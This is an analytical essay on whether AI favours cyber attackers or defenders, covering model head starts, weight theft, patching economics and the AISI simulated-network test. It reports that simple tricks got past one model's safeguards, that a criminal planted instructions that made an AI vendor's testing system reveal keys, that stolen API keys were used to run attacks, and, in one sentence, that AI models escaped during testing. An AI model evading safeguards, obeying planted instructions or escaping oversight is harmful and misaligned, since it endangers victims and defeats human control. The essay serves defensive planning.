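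The last row assumes that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's researchers come close to agreeing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking. In June Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 took less than five months, measured from April.

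The gap between models is wider on harder tasks. In a test described in Hacktron's *php2shell*, a security firm gave five models a working exploit for a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, and asked them to adapt it to a different, realistic server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 could run code on its own test copy but had not broken into the target after more than 20 hours. Two other open models never completed the first step. The test covered only one exploit and one target, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare on average.

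A November test provides contrary evidence. The testing company Vals had models carry out multi-step attacks on imitation company networks. An open model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's most advanced Daybreak model. The DeepSeek attacks cost $2 to $3 each, while those with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46, according to *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report from the-geek.ru.

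A planner should assume a head start of four to seven months, and less for attacks that follow familiar steps. That is ample time to secure the browser. It is also enough for a utility to block routes to its equipment, if the utility gets access to the model in the first few weeks.

### What a stolen weights file would change

Rivals need months to build a comparable model, but a thief who copies the weights has the original as soon as it runs on the thief's own servers. The head start is therefore the shorter of two periods:

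head start = the smaller of (time until rivals catch up, time until someone steals the weights)

If someone steals the weights on day 20 of the earlier example, both the browser's users and the plant that is blocking routes to its controller lose their protection, because the browser fix takes 51 days and the barriers take 60. By day 100, both are already protected against that flaw, so a theft then would not expose them to it. Most controllers without barriers stay exposed with or without a theft, because their shutdowns come too late to benefit from the head start.

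Theft before a release is worse, because attackers then get the capability before defenders do. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra after safety tests showed that it had critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Anyone who had stolen the weights that month could have used abilities that even vetted Daybreak members had not yet received. A lab that delays a dangerous model has to protect it especially well during the delay.

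Protecting weights helps protect the grid, but how much depends on what attackers can do without them. The people who locked US water operators out of their controllers in July needed only exposed devices and simple methods. Open models already threaten somewhat better defended targets. In a joint British and American evaluation, the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged it able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone gave it access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Many small utilities fit that description, so a stolen frontier model would add little to the danger they face.

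Stolen weights would help attackers more against well-run targets, such as a large grid company or the makers of software used by thousands of plants. Hacktron's test suggests that the best closed models are still better than open ones at adapting an exploit to a defended server, and Frenos found a similar gap when models planned attacks on industrial networks.

How much a stolen model helps attackers also depends on who has it. A state able to steal weights from a lab already has skilled hackers, so the model would mainly let it attack more targets at once. Criminals would gain more if the state or a careless employee let the weights spread. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that even this would be catastrophic. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that if Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks but not a new kind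 of danger, because finding an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. As evidence, Lambert cites the lack of visible harm in the first month after GLM-5.3's release. But a wave of critical flaws became public in October, and Lambert, who admits to not being a security expert, still holds the view, but nervously.

Even on Lambert's view, a theft would cause attacks to rise some months sooner, while defenders are still preparing for them and might not know about the theft. A lab that discovers a theft should tell the members of its access programme the same day. A utility still testing a filter could then decide to install it at once.

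## Will AI help defence more than attack?

Once a head start of a few months is over, attackers and defenders have models of similar strength, and security depends on which side gains more from them. International relations scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) stress that this balance exists only for a particular objective, kind of conflict and set of actors. AI could therefore make web browsers harder to break into while making waterworks easier to shut down.

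The case for expecting AI-assisted defence to outpace AI-assisted attack has five premises:

1. Defenders can search their own code and networks before attackers do.
2. Software contains a limited number of exploitable flaws, so defenders can use them up.
3. Fixes reach running systems before attackers can exploit the flaws.
4. Defenders have models at least as good as the attackers' models.
5. Somebody pays for the searching and the fixing.

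If all five hold for a system, attackers have fewer ways into it every month. If one fails, the argument fails for that system.

### Searching first

Owners who hold both the code and the servers can search them for weaknesses before attackers do. In a two-week sprint, AISI had frontier models look for wrong settings in a test version of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real faults. An outsider would have had to break in before seeing most of those settings. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University, adds in the university's *Managing Mythos* that exploiting a weak spot after finding it still takes access, time, skill and sometimes luck.

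Defenders lose this advantage when anyone can buy or download the software. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that unpacked the firmware of network appliances, had AI agents look for flaws in it, and tested exploits on laboratory copies. A utility that owns the same appliance usually can't see its source code either, and its staff have other work besides looking for flaws.

### Dense or sparse flaws

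In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix leaves attackers noticeably worse off, but if they are dense, one more fix hardly matters. The same year the security researcher Dan Geer proposed that the US government outbid everyone for zero-days and publish them, which makes sense only if vulnerabilities are sparse.

This is an old dispute. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* tested whether the stock of flaws in a program becomes depleted. It took flaws from a public database, worked out when each had entered its program, and checked whether people found fewer as the software aged. Of the groups of flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. The estimate most favourable to depletion gave the stock a half-life of about two and a half years, but the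 data were also consistent with no depletion.

Rescorla also asked when a defender who finds a flaw should publish a fix, since publication shows attackers where to look. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if:

p × (damage before the fix + damage after it) > damage after it

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, and the damage after the fix is to machines that have not installed it. Suppose a browser updates itself within a week, so that nine-tenths of the damage from a flaw would come before the fix. Publishing the flaw is then right if p is above 10 per cent. For a controller that can be updated only during a shutdown, which may be years away, nine-tenths of the damage might come after the fix, and p has to be above 90 per cent. Rescorla thought p was usually tiny and found little evidence that publishing was worthwhile.

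Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* found more evidence than Rescorla had that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A 2006 study by Ozment and Stuart Schechter used more data and found that the rate of discovery began to fall later, and fell more slowly, than Ozment had predicted. In a later thesis, Ozment still found evidence of a falling rate, and strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same flaws. Rescorla and Ozment may both be right if developers gradually remove the flaws from the old code of one carefully searched program, while most software gets no such attention.

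AI probably raises p, the chance that attackers and defenders discover the same flaw, because people who run similar models over the same code find the same flaws. More than a third of the findings in OpenAI's internal search were duplicates, and most of the duplicates Anthropic reported were bugs its own models had found more than once. Much of this overlap comes from a single company's models, so it may overstate how often attackers with a different model would find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that any overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the defender.

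The AI-era totals don't settle whether flaws are dense. Anthropic's count of candidate vulnerabilities rose from about 23,000 to 38,000 in five months, but that total depends on how much code it scanned and with which model. Repeated searches of one program are more informative. In curl, Mythos found one minor vulnerability in the spring and a later scan found five, all minor, so serious flaws there seem scarce. In Firefox, however, Mythos found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities as an earlier model had found two browser versions before, so a model that finds few flaws in a program can miss many that a later model finds.

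The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

total ≈ flaws found by search 1 × flaws found by search 2 ÷ flaws found by both

Forescout's AI search of embedded networking software found 99 flaws, 33 of which were among 82 already known. That suggests about 246 flaws in all (82 × 99 ÷ 33), with nearly 100 still undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because the system used rules learned from earlier findings, which inflates the overlap. On this evidence, the number of flaws is finite, but one good AI search finds far from all of them.

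Defenders can also make flaws scarcer by removing whole types of them, as translating C into Rust does for memory errors. In his 2004 reply to Rescorla, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the OpenBSD developer Damien Miller advised searching for every instance of a mistake after finding one, which often takes little extra work.

### When more searching helps attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled what happens when both sides search harder. Software has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. If both find flaws at random, the chance that defenders already know any flaw an attacker finds is D ÷ N. The model assumes that defenders close every flaw they find, so the attackers can use only the rest:

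usable flaws = A × (1 − D ÷ N)

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit until each side has found half of them, and defenders benefit after that. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, attackers can use 9 on average, because defenders will have found the other one. If each side finds 50, attackers can use 25. If each finds 90, attackers are back to 9, and if each finds all 100, they have none. The two sides mostly find different flaws early on and mostly the same ones later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is worth far more finished than half built.

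Defenders in 2026 find flaws much faster than they close them. The model can allow for this by adding q, the share of found flaws for which a fix or barrier is actually in place:

usable flaws = A × (1 − q × D ÷ N)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders close all they find | Usable if they close half | Usable if they close a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
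| 50 | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 82 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, attackers gain whenever both sides search more, however much they already search. By November, maintainers had released patches for about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That figure doesn't measure how many of the patches had been installed.

This weakens the premise that fixes arrive in time, much more so for critical infrastructure than for frequently updated software such as Chrome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes the difference to "patch lag". An operator can raise q without waiting for a patch by cutting the routes to a device, and AI speeds this up.

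Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools would decisively favour defence in the long run if they let defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They call the short-run effect ambiguous. AI that helps people write code faster may also add flaws faster, and each stronger model lets people find flaws they couldn't find before.

### Whose models are better

Vetted defenders now have models roughly four to seven months ahead of the best ones anyone can download. But attackers have other ways to get a good model. Anthropic found criminals stealing its customers' API keys, the credentials that let a program use the model, and using them to run attacks. One intruder used a victim's key for about three weeks. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name.

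A thief with a stolen key still faces the developer's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one determined attempt to reach an unreleased model has also failed. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system that made it reveal the keys it held, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed.

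Defenders can't count on this advantage for long. AISI thinks open-weight models with abilities like Astra's may appear in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) also points out that defenders have little or no performance advantage left when a field nears a ceiling on performance, and safety then depends on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence.

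### Who pays

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to leave the country better protected after a "painful correction" for organisations that can't use it. In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he says the under-appreciated danger is that AI will reveal how vulnerable organisations are when they lack the capacity to respond.

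Paying for AI models is the smaller part of the problem, because people still have to test and install each fix. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that almost nobody can afford to upgrade everything at once. The people who would suffer from an outage also don't set the budget.

Cheaper attacks also change who is worth attacking. A criminal profits if:

chance of success × expected takings > cost of the attempt

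Suppose a successful attack on a small firm would yield $10,000, but an attempt by skilled people costs $20,000. Attacking the firm is then unprofitable, however weak its defences. The stronger model in AISI's December test had a median cost of $168 per run, and at that cost attacks would be profitable if more than 1.7 per cent succeeded. Many small organisations relied on not being worth attacking, and cheap attacks remove that protection before anyone has paid for other defences.

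### The case for the attacker

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to close them all.
2. An attacker can afford failed attempts.
3. An attacker learns at once whether an attack worked.
4. An attacker does not wait for maintenance windows.

Rescorla cites a theoretical version, by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, of the claim that an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a large program has 10,000 flaws, and the defenders find 1,000 while one attacker finds a single flaw. There is only a 10 per cent chance that the defenders have found the attacker's flaw.

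The advantage shifts to the defender once the attacker is inside, because the intruder has to take many steps unnoticed and the defender needs to catch only one. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on, about 11 per cent of intrusions finish unnoticed (0.8^10). Making sure that someone acts is hard. Hugging Face's tools raised several signals in July before anyone connected them.

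The NCSC's latest annual report, as summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote services. Defenders who secure those four routes well would stop most current attacks, though attackers would look for other routes if every organisation did the same.

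AI lets attackers retry failed attacks with less effort. If Astra's safeguards let through 8.5 per cent of forbidden requests and each try were independent, ten tries would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one answer. However, OpenAI can see the failed tries and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Attackers avoid such penalties by testing their attacks where defenders can't see the failures. The Russian-speaking spies in Anthropic's report tested malware against security products before sending it to victims, and the Chinese-speaking group hacked its own copies of appliances.

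Quick feedback may be the attackers' most lasting advantage. An AI agent can test whether an exploit gives it control of a machine and keep improving the exploit without human help. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. Success at breaking into a system is easy to check, but a claim that a network is secure is not, because a defender who finds nothing may have searched badly. Defenders narrow the gap when they make their work checkable by machine, for example with an input that triggers a vulnerability, a replay of last month's traffic or a mathematical proof.

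Even if the optimistic case is right, maintenance windows will still delay patches. Operators can only work around this with barriers, which limit how much a faster attacker gains from the delay.

### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations and included two undergraduates. One of the group's automated searches of network appliances, which continued while its operators were away, found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

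A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month, running the whole campaign on stolen API keys. Working with Claude, the activist found a previously undocumented weakness in how the website software WordPress reinstalls itself and used it on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a campaign-management platform, and planted malicious code in one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the activist back in. The same tactic could work against utilities that plan to recover from backups.

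Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group worked at a larger scale, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and in about 34 hours collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies.

These cases come from one developer, which can describe only the attackers it caught using its models. Nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison. The attackers used models weaker than Mythos and Fable, so the report understates how much the strongest models would help attackers if their safeguards failed.

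Most of the intrusions by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen credentials rather than an unknown flaw. Even if defenders found and fixed every software flaw, attackers would still have a common way in, so the dispute over whether flaws are dense or sparse covers only part of the problem. Defenders can, however, cancel a credential in seconds.

### The December 2026 test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected it to stay unbeaten through 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten it in every run they completed. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for the model to find.

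The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own account system. Staff log in once for all services, administrators use a dedicated computer, and security software runs on the machines. The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no network password. Their task was to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the research section.

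| Model | Runs won | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Both models did original research, forming theories about how the protected services worked, designing experiments to test those theories, and building or repairing their own tools.

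Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what made the attack easier. Most importantly, nobody was monitoring the range. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. A mistake in the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches from September onwards, and the range had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

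The test may also understate what the models can do. AISI says that better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results, and it calls the scores a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Tests on real products suggest that attackers still have room to improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the firm's Hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the Elite ones. The model did worse on Medium challenges (30 per cent) than on Hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

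The pace of improvement may matter more than any single score. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### What a test without defenders can show

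Twelve wins in twelve attempts imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). AISI's result is strong evidence that careful configuration and automatic security software don't stop these models by themselves. It doesn't show how often the models would beat a company that also has people investigating alerts. The NCSC's Peter Haigh likewise warned against reading the result as proof that AI can get past a capable security team.

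The recorded times give some idea of how much a security team could help. Suppose the team has a 10 per cent chance per hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. GPT-6 Astra's median run would then go unnoticed about 1 per cent of the time (0.9^42.6), compared with 20 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 57 per cent for its fastest. The newer model's speed would matter much more against a network with a security team than it did in AISI's test, where both models always succeeded. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and a model told to stay hidden might be slower or harder to spot.

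A direct contest between AI attackers and AI defenders would replace that invented number with a measured one. DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge is a precedent, though it used only software made for the contest. The Russian-speaking group that automatically rebuilt its malware provided a partial test in the field. The security products did not adapt in reply, so this is evidence only about fixed detection against an adapting attacker. Anthropic's conclusion that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" is best read with the same limit in mind.

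A fair contest would use the same model on both sides and repeat each attack with the defending agent switched off. It would also count the legitimate work the defender interrupted, because otherwise an agent could win by disconnecting every computer. The NCSC proposes something close to this for daily use, with "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that respond to attacks. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of Forescout supports the idea but warns that in industrial and medical systems the wrong defensive action can do as much damage as an attack.

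### Where the experts disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that defenders have a short time to act. OpenAI titled its account of its own clean-up *The defender's window is closing*, and Anthropic thinks models' ability to attack is improving faster than defences are. Both companies sell models to defenders, so they benefit if defenders feel they must act quickly, but they also gave up revenue by holding models back.

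Schneier has been more hopeful about the technology than about the companies. In a 2018 essay that Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, he expected AI to help defence more than attack because defence then relied more on slow human work. That view is consistent with his June 2026 complaint about Glasswing's missing patches if AI has sped up finding flaws but people still do most of the work of protecting systems.

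Simonovich treats the summer's escapes by AI models under test as near-misses and writes that today's agents are "the least-capable threats future infrastructure will ever face". Simonovich proposes that suppliers and operators first speed up every step of patching. Over the next few years, they should add firewalls, separated networks and lists of permitted programs to protect equipment that will never get a patch. Eventually, security upkeep should become part of each plant's design and budget, because a secure system can become vulnerable within days.

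Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against AI risks, and expect the pace of progress to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. They therefore disagree with the AI companies about what defenders lack. Wider access programmes are the most urgent remedy if defenders lack access to strong models, but better models help much less if they lack staff, spare parts and the authority to make changes. The backlog of confirmed but unpatched flaws supports the second explanation for open-source software, and utilities' yearly shutdowns support it for industrial equipment.

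*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out whether attackers or defenders are ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal either way is to shift the balance towards defence. That is sound advice for setting policy, but an operator deciding whether to connect a pump to the internet still needs to know which side has the advantage on that system.

### Cloud software, model weights and power grids

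| Premise | Cloud software | Model weights | Power grids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders can search first | Yes, the owner has the code and the servers | Yes for the lab's own systems, no for spies or bought chips | Partly, since suppliers keep the code and a scan can crash old devices |
| Defenders can use up the flaws | Slowly, while new code adds more | Only for routes that depend on software flaws | No for controllers that obey any command, yes for the routes to them |
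| Fixes arrive in time | Within days | Within days for the lab's code, years for chips and buildings | Often after a year or more, but barriers take weeks |
| Defenders' models are as good | Yes, for vetted companies | Yes, because the lab has its model first | Only if the utility gets access and has someone to use it |
| Somebody pays | Usually | Partly, since rivals may spend less | Often not |

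Cloud software comes closest to meeting all five premises. During the transition, AI should help defence more than attack at companies that fix their own code quickly, while companies that leave old servers running will do worse. Stolen credentials will remain the main weakness until logins resist phishing and tokens expire quickly. In the long run, defence does well if companies fix flaws faster than their developers and AI tools add them, which languages such as Rust make easier.

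Protecting model weights is a different problem, because one theft is enough and the lab can't undo it. If attackers had a 5 per cent chance of success each year, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5). The lab can shorten the period in which a theft would matter. The chance is about 10 per cent over two years, after which newer models may have overtaken the stolen one.

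A lab also has defences that don't depend on finding flaws before an attacker does, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data. During the transition, states still have the advantage over labs rated around SL3, because AI does too little to speed up the work of making secure chips, constructing secure buildings and vetting staff. Defence could gain the advantage in the long run if labs do that work, and lose it again if they keep the weights on more and more rented machines. Neither outcome depends mainly on whether software flaws are common or rare.

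Power grids meet the fewest of the conditions under which AI would favour defence, and attackers will probably gain more there for years. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure in the next two years. Utilities with few staff will still be removing exposed devices while attackers use models that can adapt to each plant. Whether defenders gain more in the long run depends on when operators replace controllers that accept commands from anyone. AI doesn't change how long grid equipment lasts or provide the money to replace it.

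A power grid can survive a successful attack, as Poland's did in December 2025. An operator that has prepared to run the grid manually and recover quickly can limit the harm even while attackers keep the advantage.
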